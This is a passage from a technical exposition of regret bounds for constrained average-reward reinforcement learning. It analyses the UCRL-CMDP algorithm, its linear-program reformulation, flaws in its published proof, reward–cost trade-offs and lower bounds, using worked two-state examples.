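with 1 in place of N for untried pairs. The constant b is larger than 1, and the designer picks it. The probabilities from each state and action must also be non-negative and add up to one.

At the start of each episode, the agent chooses an occupation measure μ together with a transition model p′ from the confidence set. The objective and constraints are the same as in the linear program for known dynamics, except that p′ replaces the true transition probabilities in the flow balance. The agent then converts μ into a policy in the usual way.

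Every episode lasts T^α steps, rounded up, and Singh and colleagues set α to 1/3. With T = 1,000,000, there are 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, so the agent replans far more often than under UCRL2. An earlier version of the algorithm, called UCB-CMDP, used UCRL2's rule, which starts a new episode when the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles. Singh and colleagues use the fixed length in their proof of the T^(2/3) bound.

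If no plausible model and policy meet the thresholds, the agent follows an arbitrary stationary policy chosen before the first step. When the confidence set contains the true model, that model satisfies all the conditions together with any policy that truly meets the thresholds, so the agent needs the fallback only if the set misses the true model. Singh and colleagues estimate that, with b = 2 and α = 1/3, the probability of a miss in at least one episode is at most T^(−1/3), or 1% for a million steps.

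The two-state model shows how the agent uses its freedom to choose the dynamics. Suppose θ is again the only unknown, T = 1,000,000, b = 2, and the estimate is exactly 0.8. The threshold limits the best planned average reward to 0.55, but the agent can plan to reach 0.55 with many values of θ, each of which requires a different policy. The table gives the two extremes at two stages of learning.

| Visits to action 1 | Assumed θ | How often the agent takes action 1 in state 1 | Planned average cost | True average cost |
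|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.648 (lowest plausible) | 75% | 0.55 | 0.592 |
| 2,500 | 0.952 (highest plausible) | 25% | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 100,000 | 0.776 (lowest plausible) | 40% | 0.55 | 0.554 |
| 100,000 | 0.824 (highest plausible) | 34% | 0.55 | 0.547 |

An agent that assumes too low a value of θ takes action 1 too often and exceeds the cost limit. If it assumes too high a value, it leaves part of the allowed cost unused. Both errors shrink as the confidence set shrinks, so UCRL-CMDP can exceed the limit while it learns, but by less and less. The average cost of UCRL2, by contrast, stays at 0.615. A designer can lower the cost regret by planning with stricter limits, but this sacrifices some reward.

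### Balanced optimism

Singh and colleagues call their principle "balanced optimism in the face of uncertainty". UCRL2 lets the agent combine any policy with any plausible model, and UCRL-CMDP restricts it to combinations that meet the cost thresholds. Without the cost constraints, the planning problem would be the same as UCRL2's, apart from the shape of the confidence set.

The agent is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, although the word "balanced" might suggest caution. Singh and colleagues show this with an equivalent description of the algorithm. Each policy gets an index, which is the highest average reward it would earn in any plausible model in which it meets the thresholds. If there is no such model, the index is minus infinity. The agent follows a policy with the highest index.

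If the true model is plausible, a policy that truly meets the thresholds has an index at least as high as its true average reward, so the agent never rules out the best policy. A policy that truly exceeds a threshold remains a candidate only while it meets the thresholds in some plausible model. In the two-state model, always taking action 1 would meet the threshold if θ were 0.611 or less. With an estimate of 0.8, such values stay plausible until the agent has taken action 1 about 1,630 times. Until then, this policy ties for the highest index, and the agent may follow it. Each time the agent does so, it collects more data about θ, and these data eventually rule the policy out.

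A more cautious agent could use only policies that meet the cost thresholds in every plausible model. At the start, when almost every model is plausible, there may be no such policy. The agent would then need a safe policy to start from, as Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm does. UCRL-CMDP avoids this requirement by accepting that some of its early policies will exceed the thresholds.

UCRL-CMDP's optimism also removes the need for forced exploration. The earlier agent gave up on action 1 after reaching state 2 in only two of five tries. With so few visits, ε is greater than 1, so every value of θ from 0 to 1 is plausible. Under UCRL-CMDP, the agent plans for an average reward of 0.55, which it can't reach with action 0 alone. Even if it assumes that θ is 1, it has to take action 1 in at least 22% of its visits to state 1. It keeps trying the action until the data either confirms the action's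 value or rules out every θ above 0.5, and ruling those out is extremely unlikely when the true θ is 0.8.

The agent also doesn't need a strictly feasible policy, meaning one that meets the thresholds with slack. With a threshold of exactly 0.5, an agent that relies on its estimates alone finds no policy that meets the threshold whenever it slightly overestimates the cost of action 0. UCRL-CMDP still has a solution even then, because the true probabilities lie within the margin of error around the estimates. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that some policy meets the thresholds, but not that any policy does so with slack. They also assume that the model is unichain.

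### Is the planning problem a linear program?

UCRL2 can choose its optimistic model state by state, since the best plausible model is the one that sends the agent to states of high value. UCRL-CMDP has to choose the whole occupation measure and the whole model together. A state with a high value for the reward may also have high costs, and whether the agent can visit it and stay within the cost limits depends on what it does in all the other states.

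This makes the problem look hard because the flow balance in UCRL-CMDP multiplies two unknowns, μ(s′,b) and p′(s′,b,s). In the linear program for known dynamics, only μ(s′,b) is unknown. Provodin and colleagues cite the product of unknowns as a serious drawback of the algorithm.

The difficulty is that the average of two valid solutions may not be valid. In the two-state model, let u and v be the shares of time that the agent spends in state 1 taking actions 0 and 1, and let w be its share of time in state 2. The flow balance is 0.5u + θv = 0.5w. Early in learning, when every θ is plausible, both of these solutions satisfy it:

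| | θ | u | v | w | 0.5u + θv | 0.5w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Solution B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Their average | 0.75 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

The last two numbers in the bottom row differ, so the average breaks the flow balance. In a linear program, an average of feasible solutions is always feasible, and solvers depend on this.

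A change of variables removes the product. Let q(s,a,s′) = μ(s,a) × p′(s,a,s′), which is the share of steps in which the agent is in s, takes a and then moves to s′. Adding up q(s,a,s′) over s′ gives back μ(s,a), because the probabilities p′ add up to one. Every condition can then be written with q alone:

| Part | With μ and p′ | With q, where μ(s,a) stands for the sum of q(s,a,s′) over s′ |
|---|---|---|
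| Objective | maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) | unchanged |
| Cost constraints | Σ μ(s,a) cᵢ(s,a) ≤ τᵢ | unchanged |
| Flow balance | Σₐ μ(s,a) = Σ μ(s′,b) p′(s′,b,s) | Σₐ μ(s,a) = Σ q(s′,b,s) |
| Confidence set | −ε(s,a) ≤ p′(s,a,s′) − p̂(s,a,s′) ≤ ε(s,a) | −ε(s,a) μ(s,a) ≤ q(s,a,s′) − p̂(s,a,s′) μ(s,a) ≤ ε(s,a) μ(s,a) |
| Normalisation | Σ μ(s,a) = 1, every μ(s,a) ≥ 0 | Σ q(s,a,s′) = 1, every q(s,a,s′) ≥ 0 |

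The estimates p̂ and the margins ε are known numbers, so every line in the right-hand column is linear. The agent recovers the model by dividing q(s,a,s′) by μ(s,a), and where μ(s,a) is zero it can use any plausible probabilities. The linear program neither loses nor adds solutions, so it has the same optimum as the original problem.

In the example, solution A has q(1,1,2) = 0.1 and solution B has q(1,1,2) = 0. Averaging them gives q(1,1,2) = 0.05 and v = 0.05, which corresponds to θ = 1 instead of 0.75. The flow into state 2 is then 0.5 × 0.425 + 0.05 = 0.2625, as required.

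This explains why the literature disagrees on whether UCRL-CMDP is efficient. In their preprint, Singh and colleagues call the planning problem a linear program, although their formulation contains the product. Provodin and colleagues call it an "exhausting non-linear program" and rate the algorithm "inefficient", by which they mean that it runs in polynomial time but takes longer than necessary. They estimate that it needs at least (S²A)⁴ operations per episode, which is about a trillion for a grid with 16 states and 4 actions. They tested UCRL-CMDP only on the smallest of their three environments. Yet Provodin and colleagues also describe a linear program for one of Chen and colleagues' algorithms, with variables indexed by state, action, step within an episode and next state. Without the step index, the same choice of variables makes UCRL-CMDP's problem linear too.

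So the product is not a real obstacle, and what Provodin and colleagues found with a nonlinear program may not apply to the linear one. Yu, Bae and Lee describe a harder case, in which another algorithm by Chen and colleagues also limits the span of the bias functions. Those limits generally make the set of valid solutions nonconvex, and no efficient method is known for solving the resulting problem.

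UCRL-CMDP is still slower than it might be, for two other reasons. First, the linear program has S²A unknowns instead of SA, or 1,024 instead of 64 for the grid with 16 states. Standard software can handle a program of that size, but a grid with 64 states needs 16,384 unknowns. Second, the agent has to solve a new program every T^(1/3) steps, which is 10,000 times in a run of a million steps.

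## Why does the regret of UCRL-CMDP grow as T^(2/3)?

The T^(2/3) bound comes from a trade-off in how long the agent keeps each policy, a period called an episode. Each change of policy can add a little regret, which favours long episodes, but another term in the proof grows with episode length. Both effects are of order T^(2/3) when an episode lasts T^(1/3) steps.

### The theorem and its assumptions

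Singh and colleagues prove that the expected reward regret of UCRL-CMDP, and the expected regret for each cost, are at most

4·T_M·((√2 + 1)·√(SAT) + T^(2/3)·√log(SAT²)) + C·T^(2/3)/(1 − ρ) + a remainder of about 1.

T_M is the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. The constants C and ρ describe how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For every stationary policy and every starting state, the agent's distribution over states after t steps is within C·ρ^t of the long-run distribution. In the two-state model, T_M is 2, ρ is 0.3 and C can be 1. With these values, the formula gives about 484,000 for a million steps.

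The theorem assumes that the model is unichain and that some policy meets the thresholds. But the bound is useful only if T_M is finite, which is a stronger condition than unichain. In the hall with side rooms, if each trip into a room and back takes two steps, a policy that picks a particular room with probability 0.001 needs about 2,000 steps to reach it. Policies with smaller probabilities take even longer, without limit, so T_M is infinite even though every policy has a single recurrent class. Leaving out the rooms that a policy never visits does not make T_M finite, because these policies do visit the room, though very rarely. T_M is finite only if all policies keep returning to the same states. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the theorem as a result for ergodic models.

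### From model errors to losses per step

The proof first bounds the regret from episodes in which the confidence set does not contain the true model. With b = 2, the probability of this is at most 1/T in each episode. Even if the agent loses 1 at every step of such episodes, they add at most about 1 to the expected regret of the whole run.

Now suppose the set contains the true model. For a policy π, let Δ(π) be a limit on how much its average reward, or any of its average costs, can differ between the true model and a plausible one. Singh and colleagues bound the loss using each policy's index, its highest average reward in any plausible model where it meets the thresholds:

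- If a policy's true average cost is more than Δ(π) above a threshold, the policy exceeds that threshold in every plausible model. Its index is then minus infinity. The best policy has an index of at least r*, so the agent never picks the costly one.
- The policy that the agent does pick has an index of at least r*. Its true average reward is at most Δ(π) below its index, and therefore at most Δ(π) below r*.

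In each episode, the average reward of the agent's policy is at most Δ(π) below the optimum, and each average cost is at most Δ(π) above its limit. The argument doesn't use Lagrange multipliers, so the theorem doesn't have to assume that a strictly feasible policy exists.

Singh and colleagues set Δ(π) to twice the largest value, over all states s, of Σₐ π(a|s)·ε(s,a), where ε is the margin of error in the confidence set. This definition can be conservative. In the two-state model with a million steps and θ as the only unknown, it takes about 54,000 visits to action 1 to exclude the policy that always takes that action. With an estimate of 0.8, the algorithm itself drops this policy after about 1,630 visits.

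### How far a small error carries

In other models, this value of Δ(π) is too small. Consider a chain with two states in which the agent leaves either state with probability 0.01 per step, so it spends half its time in each. Suppose that in a plausible model it leaves state 1 with probability 0.011 and state 2 with probability 0.009. Each probability is off by 0.001, but the share of time in state 2 is now 0.011/0.020, or 55%. If state 2 has a cost of 1 and state 1 has none, the average cost rises by 0.05, which is 50 times the error in each probability.

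Small errors build up because the agent makes a slightly wrong prediction at every step, and a slow chain takes a long time to forget each one. Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, worked out how much they can add up to. Summed over the states, the absolute change in the long-run shares of time is at most

(n̂ + C·ρ^n̂/(1 − ρ)) × the row error.

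The row error is the largest total absolute change in the transition probabilities out of any one state. The number n̂ is the first step at which C·ρ^n̂ is at most 1. In the slow chain, C = 1, ρ = 0.98 and n̂ = 0, so the factor in brackets is 50. The row error is 0.002, so the bound is 0.1. This equals the actual total change, since one share rises by 0.05 and the other falls by 0.05. Mitrophanov used the eigenvalues of the chains to obtain factors of about 38 and 188 for two three-state models of ion channels.

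Singh and colleagues state this inequality in their appendix and cite it for their value of Δ(π), but they leave out the factor in brackets. They also bound the error in each probability separately, whereas Mitrophanov's bound uses the sum of the errors over all next states, which can be up to S times as large. Correcting the theorem therefore requires larger constants but doesn't change the exponent of T, because neither factor depends on T.

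The inequality only requires that the effect of the starting state fade over time in the true chain. The plausible model can behave quite differently. Early in learning, for example, the agent may consider it possible that action 1 never takes it out of state 1.

### Choosing the episode length

The proof next adds up the loss per step over the run. Δ(π) depends on the state the agent knows least well, and only visits to that state reduce the error there, so the proof needs a minimum number of visits to each state. By Markov's inequality, the agent reaches any given state within 2·T_M steps with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever policy it follows. An episode of n steps therefore contains, on average, at least about n/(4·T_M) visits to each state, which gives the factor 4·T_M in the theorem. For an episode of 100 steps in the two-state model, the estimate is 12 visits, while the true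 average is at least 38.

The margin ε shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state-action pair. The total loss is then at most a constant times the sum, over all pairs and episodes, of the expected visits divided by √N. Jaksch and colleagues showed that the same sum with actual visits in place of expected visits is at most (√2 + 1)·√(SAT), which is the first term in the theorem.

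Their bound requires that the agent never visits a state-action pair more often during an episode than in all earlier episodes together. UCRL2's stopping rule guarantees this, but UCRL-CMDP's fixed-length episodes do not. Singh and colleagues use the bound anyway. This gap in the proof is easy to repair, because it affects a pair only until the agent has visited it about as many times as there are steps in an episode. With episodes of T^α steps, the correction is at most about 2·S·A·T^α. For the two-state model with α = 1/3 and a million steps, this is 800, compared with about 4,800 for the main sum.

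Two other terms depend on the episode length. The first accounts for changes of policy and is at most C/(1 − ρ) per episode. There are T^(1−α) episodes, so this term is of order T^(1−α) in total.

The other term covers the difference between actual and expected visits. Singh and colleagues bound it with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. If n random terms each have a mean of zero given the past, and none is larger than c, their sum is very unlikely to be much more than c·√n. Here n is the number of episodes, T^(1−α), and c is the length of an episode, T^α, so c·√n is T^((1+α)/2).

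For a million steps, leaving out constants, the two terms are:

| α | Steps per episode | Episodes | Changes of policy, T^(1−α) | Fluctuating visits, T^((1+α)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,162 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |

The larger of the two terms is smallest when they are equal. Setting 1 − α = (1 + α)/2 gives α = 1/3, and both terms are then T^(2/3).

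Singh and colleagues also drop a logarithmic factor when they sum over the episodes. The margin ε contains √(2·log(T^b·S·A)), which is about 7.6 in the two-state example, but the final bound omits it. With this factor, the bound for a million steps exceeds 3.5 million, which is more than the agent could lose.

### Does the regret really grow that fast?

Singh and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithms, but they do not show that it ever grows this fast. Their treatment of the fluctuating visits is very cautious. They divide each fluctuation by √N but then use only the fact that √N is at least 1. Once the agent has visited a pair 100,000 times, √N is about 316, so an episode of 100 steps can add at most about 0.3 to the sum for that pair, whereas their bound allows for 100.

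A bound on the expected regret doesn't need this term. The actual number of visits equals the expected number on average, so the fluctuations have a mean of zero. Dividing by √N doesn't change this, because the agent already knows N when an episode begins. Singh and colleagues first bound the fluctuations with high probability and then convert the result into a bound on the mean.

Without this term, longer episodes improve the bound. The remaining terms are √(SAT), an allowance of order T^(1−α) for changes of policy, and a correction of order T^α for early episodes. All of these grow as √T when α = 1/2, which means replanning every 1,000 steps of a million-step run instead of every 100. The same proof would then give an expected regret of order √T, up to logarithms, under the same assumptions, including a finite T_M.

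Chen and colleagues see the lack of a tight bound on the span of the estimated bias function as the main obstacle to √T regret. The argument with longer episodes avoids the span, but T_M multiplies the main term of its regret bound, so the bound is useless in any model where some policy can avoid a state that others keep visiting. UCRL2 still has a √T regret guarantee in such models if they are communicating.

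### Why UCRL2's proof does not carry over

UCRL2's √T bound relies on the span of the planned state values being at most the diameter D. When the true model is plausible, the agent can plan to take the true model's fastest route to any state whose value exceeds the current state's by more than D.

Cost thresholds can make such a detour unaffordable. Suppose that, in the two rooms joined by an open door, the agent earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in the right room, and earns and pays nothing in the left room. The threshold is 0.5. An agent that leaves whichever room it is in with probability q per step spends half its time in each. Its average reward and average cost are both 0.5, so this policy is optimal for every positive q. For the left room, the equation for the bias function h is

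h(left) + 0.5 = (1 − q)·h(left) + q·h(right),

which gives h(right) − h(left) = 0.5/q. With q = 0.01 the span is 50, although the agent can cross in one step and D is 1. With a smaller q the span is larger still, and nothing in the linear program favours a large q. The agent's movements are the same as in the slow chain, where errors of 0.001 changed the average cost by 0.05.

Without a threshold, the agent would never choose q = 0.01. It would cross immediately to the right room, which is worth 50 more than the left, and stay there. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value in this sense is called greedy, and UCRL2's planning method produces greedy policies. In the example, the greedy policy has an average cost of 1, twice the threshold. Because a greedy policy may exceed the threshold, an optimal policy under constraints need not be greedy for the reward. Yu, Bae and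 Lee give this as the reason the usual arguments about the span fail.

Penalizing the cost only partly solves the problem. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the adjusted reward r − (c − 0.5) is 0.5 in both rooms, so the large spans for reward and cost cancel and the bias function of the adjusted reward has a span of zero. But this controls only the sum of the reward regret and the cost regret, and the cost regret can still be large if the agent also earns extra reward.

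Ergodicity does not remove the difficulty either. Chen and colleagues note that in an ergodic model the mixing time limits the span under the true dynamics, but the agent's estimated model may not be ergodic. They found that two 2021 papers by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal had overlooked the problem. One applied UCRL2's span bound to a policy computed under constraints. The other stated that the span is at most D for every stationary policy, which is false in the two-room example with q = 0.01.

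Later algorithms avoid this obstacle. For ergodic models, Chen and colleagues improve the policy in small steps instead of computing a new optimistic plan, while Yu, Bae and Lee add the accumulated cost to the state so the agent can use greedy policies again.

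## How far can reward be traded against cost, and what can no algorithm achieve?

UCRL-CMDP has the same regret bound for the reward and for every cost, but a designer may care more about some of these than others. The operator of a radio, for instance, might accept higher power use to be surer of short queues. Singh and colleagues give a modified algorithm that lowers the cost regrets at the expense of reward. They also prove a lower bound on a weighted sum of the regrets, which limits how well any learning algorithm can do.

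### Planning against lower thresholds

The modified algorithm plans each episode as if the threshold for cost i were τᵢ − bᵢε instead of τᵢ. The amount ε is the same for all costs. The designer picks each bᵢ between 0 and 1, with larger values for the costs that matter most. The estimates, confidence sets and episode length of T^(1/3) steps stay the same.

Unlike the basic algorithm, this one needs a strictly feasible policy. Some stationary policy must keep every average cost below τᵢ − ε, because otherwise it might be impossible to meet the lowered thresholds. Let η be the smallest gap between that policy's average costs and the levels τᵢ − ε. Compared with the basic algorithm,

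- the bound on the expected regret for cost i falls by bᵢεT, and
- the bound on the expected reward regret rises by zT, where z = (largest bᵢ) × ε × (largest reward − smallest reward) / η.

The proof again gives each policy an index, this time its highest average reward in any plausible model where it meets the lowered thresholds. The best policy for the lowered thresholds earns at least r* − z, so the policy the agent picks has an index at least that high. Its true average reward can then fall below r* − z, and its true average costs can exceed the lowered thresholds, by at most the error in the model.

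In the two-state model, let ε = 0.02 and b = 0.5, so the agent plans with a cost threshold of 0.54 instead of 0.55. Over a million steps, this lowers the bound on the cost regret by 10,000. Always taking action 0 has an average cost of 0.5, so η = 0.03 and z ≈ 0.33, and the bound on the reward regret rises by about 333,000. Reward and cost are equal in this model, so an agent that exactly meets the lower threshold actually loses only 0.01 of reward per step, or 10,000 in total.

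Singh and colleagues write that reducing the regret for some costs increases it for the others. In their theorem, however, only the bound on reward regret rises. The actual regret for another cost can still rise, because an agent that must reduce one cost may switch to actions that incur more of another, up to that other cost's threshold.

If ε is fixed, the reward regret grows linearly whenever lower thresholds reduce the best average reward, because the agent learns the best policy for the lowered thresholds instead of the original ones. The designer can avoid this by using a smaller ε for longer runs. If bᵢε = K/T^(1/3) for some constant K, the bound on the cost regret falls by K·T^(2/3) and the bound on the reward regret rises by a constant times T^(2/3), so both keep their previous rates. With a large enough K, the expected cost regret is at most zero. Several later algorithms also lower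 the thresholds for this purpose.

But to choose K, the agent would need to know the constants T_M, C and ρ in the original bound, which depend on the transitions it is trying to learn. Upper bounds on these constants would be enough, but loose ones would reduce reward more than necessary. The lowered thresholds must also remain achievable. With the constants as Singh and colleagues print them, the agent in the two-state model would have to lower its threshold by about 0.48 for a run of a million steps, but the threshold becomes unachievable if lowered by more than 0.05. The required reduction drops below 0.05 only for runs of more than about 1.4 billion steps.

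### What a lower threshold costs

Chen and colleagues give a simpler bound on the loss of reward. If some policy's average cost is below the original threshold by a margin m, lowering the threshold by ε reduces the best average reward by at most ε/m. Singh and colleagues measure their margin, η, from τ − ε, which is even lower than the threshold the agent plans against, so their bound is looser.

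In the proof, the agent splits its time between the optimal policy and the strictly feasible one, giving the latter a share of ε/m. The mixture's occupation measure is the weighted average of the two policies' measures, and in an ergodic model some stationary policy has exactly that measure. The mixture's average cost is at least m × ε/m = ε below the original threshold, so it meets the lowered one. The loss of reward is ε/m times the difference between the two policies' average rewards, and this difference is at most 1.

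For a reduction of 0.01 in the two-state model, the strictly feasible policy gets a share of 0.2. It earns 0.05 less than the optimal policy, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The bound replaces 0.05 with 1 and gives 0.2, which is 20 times the actual loss. It was also 20 times too high for the multiplier.

The bound is exact in other models, such as one with a single state and two actions. Action A earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 0.55, and action B earns no reward at a cost of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55, the agent can always take A. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.54, the agent has to take B a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 of reward per step.

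| Reward lost per step when the threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.54 | Two-state model | One-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Singh and colleagues, with ε = 0.02 and b = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bound of Chen and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Actual loss | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The margin is 0.05 in both models, yet the same reduction lowers reward 20 times as much in one as in the other. A designer who knows only the margin can't predict how much reward will be lost to a safety allowance.

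### What exceeding a threshold can earn

Singh and colleagues also say that an agent can make its reward regret arbitrarily small by accepting more cost. Their theorem doesn't show this, since it only covers lower thresholds, and there is a limit to what an agent can gain by exceeding one. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every learner satisfies

reward regret ≥ −λ* × cost regret − s·√(2T·log(1/δ)) − s.

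Here λ* is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost threshold τ, and s is the span of the optimal bias function when the agent maximises the adjusted reward r − λ*(c − τ). Apart from a term of order √T, exceeding the threshold can therefore add at most λ* reward per unit of excess cost.

The proof starts from the unconstrained problem with the adjusted reward. By strong duality, its best average is r*. Let h be the optimal bias function. Then no action in any state can do better than the optimum:

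r(s,a) − λ*(c(s,a) − τ) + the expected value of h at the next state ≤ r* + h(s).

Summing this inequality over the states and actions of a run gives the reward regret plus λ* times the cost regret. Most of the h terms cancel because each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. This leaves at most s, plus the random differences between the expected and actual values of h, which account for the √T term. These differences have mean zero, so the expected weighted sum of the two regrets is at least −s.

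In the two-state model, the adjusted reward is 0.55 at every step, so s is zero and the bound is exact. A learner that exceeds the limit in this model gains exactly 1 unit of reward for each unit of extra cost.

The change in reward per unit of cost can also depend on whether the threshold is raised or lowered. The best average reward is a concave function of the threshold, so each further unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the best average reward by at least λ* per unit, and raising it increases that reward by at most λ* per unit. In the one-state model, lowering the threshold from 0.55 reduces the reward by 20 per unit, but raising it adds nothing because the agent already takes action A all the time. Every value from 0 to 20 is therefore a valid multiplier, and the inequality holds for each of them. With λ* = 0, the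 inequality implies that an agent gains no reward from exceeding the threshold.

This limit is also useful for analysing algorithms. Many proofs first establish a bound B on the sum

reward regret + λ × cost regret

for every λ between 0 and 2/m. Setting λ = 0 bounds the reward regret. For the cost regret we can set λ = 2/m, but a very negative reward regret could hide a large cost regret in the sum. If we knew only that the reward regret is at least −T, the cost regret could still grow linearly. But λ* is at most 1/m, so the extra reward from exceeding the limit can offset at most half of the penalty. The cost regret is then at most m × (B + a term of order √T). Yu and colleagues use this argument for their algorithm, and Yu, Bae and Lee use a version of it to obtain a √T bound on the cost regret.

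### A lower bound on the weighted sum

An agent that knows the dynamics can keep the weighted sum of its regrets close to zero. A learner generally can't. Singh and colleagues state that for every learning algorithm there is a model in which

expected reward regret + Σ λᵢ* × expected regret for cost i ≥ 0.015·√(DSAT).

They derive this from a theorem by Jaksch and colleagues for problems without constraints. It says that for every algorithm some model with S states, A actions and diameter D leads to an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT). The derivation has three steps:

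1. Fix some multipliers λᵢ and replace the reward with r − Σ λᵢ(cᵢ − τᵢ), without any constraints. An algorithm for the constrained problem can also run on this one, so in some model its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT).
2. Rewrite that regret in terms of the regret vector. The weighted sum of the regrets is then at least 0.015·√(DSAT) minus T times the difference between the best adjusted average and r*.
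3. Set λᵢ to the optimal multipliers λᵢ*. By strong duality, the difference is then zero.

The argument has a gap between its first and last steps. The hard model in step 1 may depend on the λᵢ, and the optimal multipliers in step 3 depend on the model. If we then set the λᵢ to those multipliers, a different model may be the hard one, with different optimal multipliers. A complete proof would need a model whose optimal multipliers equal the λᵢ used to find it.

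The theorem is still true, for a much simpler reason. Suppose we add any costs between 0 and 1 to the hard model of Jaksch and colleagues and set every threshold to 1. No policy can exceed these thresholds, so all the multipliers are zero and r* is the best unconstrained average. The weighted sum is then the ordinary regret, which is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). This proves the theorem using constraints that have no effect, so it doesn't show how constraints affect regret.

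An example with a binding threshold is also easy to construct. It halves the rewards in the hard model and lets the agent choose at every step whether to take an extra reward of 1/2 at a cost of 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent can take the extra reward at half of the steps, and the multiplier is 1/2. The reward regret plus half the cost regret then equals half the regret in the original model. Each original action now has two versions, so the lower bound is about 0.005·√(DSAT), where A counts both versions. But the agent can meet the threshold exactly by taking the extra reward at every second step, without learning anything, so all of the difficulty comes from the original unconstrained model.

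A binding threshold doesn't guarantee a positive weighted sum either. In the two-state model, the multiplier is 1 and the two regrets always cancel, so the sum is zero for every learner. The lower bound holds for some models but not all.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can keep every component of the regret vector below order √T in every model. It allows zero or negative cost regret if the reward regret is large enough. A better algorithm or proof might close the gap between √T and the T^(2/3) bound for UCRL-CMDP.

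In their introduction, Singh and colleagues state a larger lower bound, of order D·S·√(AT·log T). This exceeds the bound in the theorem by a factor of √(DS·log T), or about 47 for a model with 16 states, a diameter of 10 and a million steps, ignoring constants. The larger expression has the form of UCRL2's upper bound. It can't be a lower bound when the thresholds are slack, because newer algorithms for unconstrained problems achieve lower regret. The algorithms in Boone and Zhang's work and in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) are minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case regret grows as slowly as possible, up to logarithmic factors.

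### When the learner has to meet the threshold exactly

The lower bound of Singh and colleagues doesn't depend on the margin m. A small margin makes learning harder only if the learner has to stay within the cost limits, not just approach them.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) bounds the number of samples needed by a learner with a simulator. The learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state without having to reach that state first, and its mistakes while learning are not counted against it. It must find a policy whose average reward is within β of the best. If the policy may also exceed the cost threshold by β, about SA(B + H)/β² samples are enough, given a condition on the variance. H is an upper bound on the spans of the bias functions, and B is an upper bound on the expected time an agent spends in transient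 states. If the policy may not exceed the threshold at all, every algorithm needs at least about SAH/(β²m²) samples in some weakly communicating model, where m is the margin. With a margin of 0.05, the factor 1/m² is 400.

This factor comes from the reward lost by aiming for a lower threshold. To be sure of meeting the threshold, the learner has to aim below it by as much as its cost estimate might be wrong. If this error is u, the learner may lose u/m in reward, so keeping the loss within β requires u to be at most βm. The number of samples needed for an error of u grows as 1/u², which gives 1/(β²m²).

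Wei and colleagues prove the lower bound with a family of models, each of which differs from a reference model by order βm/D in the transitions of a single state-action pair. A policy that is good enough for the reference model fails in the others, so the learner has to detect the difference, and any of about S × A pairs could be the one that differs. However, each of their policies is a random choice among deterministic policies, made before the first step and followed forever. It meets the threshold only on average over that choice, so a particular run can exceed the threshold throughout.

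Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a related bound on regret for episodic problems. Their learner starts with a known policy whose margin is d, and the policy it uses in each episode must keep the expected costs within the limits. If m is the largest margin that any policy can achieve, the regret over T episodes is at least of order

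√T/m + 1/(d·m)

in some environment, with constant probability. Their own algorithm matches this dependence on T, d and m up to logarithmic factors. With m = 0.1, d = 0.01 and a million episodes, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving aside constants.

The first term comes from two nearly identical environments. The most rewarding action has an average cost exactly at the limit in one, and about 1/√T above it in the other. Over a million episodes, this difference is about 0.001, which the learner can't reliably detect when costs are random. In the second environment, the learner has to take safer but less rewarding actions with a probability of about 1/(m√T) to stay within the limit. Since it can't tell which environment it is in, it has to do the same in the first, where this caution is unnecessary and loses about √T/m in reward over T episodes.

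The second term arises because the learner starts with little slack. Two rewarding actions swap their costs between two environments, so a different one is safe in each. A policy that is safe in both environments can take these actions with a total probability of only about d/m. Each try yields information of order m², so the learner gains about d·m per episode and needs about 1/(d·m) episodes to learn which action is safe. Until then, it mostly has to follow its less rewarding starting policy.

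The hard environments of Zuo and Stradi have single-step episodes, each equivalent to one choice in a single-state model, so the argument doesn't rely on resets. It does rely on unknown average costs, whereas work on average-cost constraints usually assumes known costs and unknown transitions. But a random move to a state with a cost or one without can represent a random cost, so a similar bound should hold for an agent that must keep the long-run average cost of every policy it uses within the threshold. Zuo and Stradi also cite a 2025 result by Stradi and colleagues that gives a bound of √T/m for learners whose total violation, counting only the positive parts, grows more slowly than √T. Neither result applies to a learner that is allowed to exceed its limits by a total of order √T.

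## How can regret be reduced to √T when every policy visits every state?

Since an agent in an ergodic model keeps returning to every state, it can measure how well its current policy does from each one instead of calculating this from an estimated model. Chen and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. With high probability, its reward regret is of order √T and its cost regret stays below an enormous constant that does not depend on T. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal obtained similar rates by planning with a model, but their first proofs contained an error about the span.

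### One episode of the algorithm

The algorithm handles one cost with threshold τ. Let m be the margin by which some policy's average cost lies below τ. The agent has to know m (though not the policy), the length of the run, the mixing time t_mix and the hitting time t_hit. At first it picks all actions with equal probability and sets the multiplier to zero. It then keeps each policy for an episode of

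H = 16 · t_mix · t_hit · (log₂ T)² steps.

In the two-state model with a million steps, an episode lasts about 33,000 steps and the run has 30 of them.

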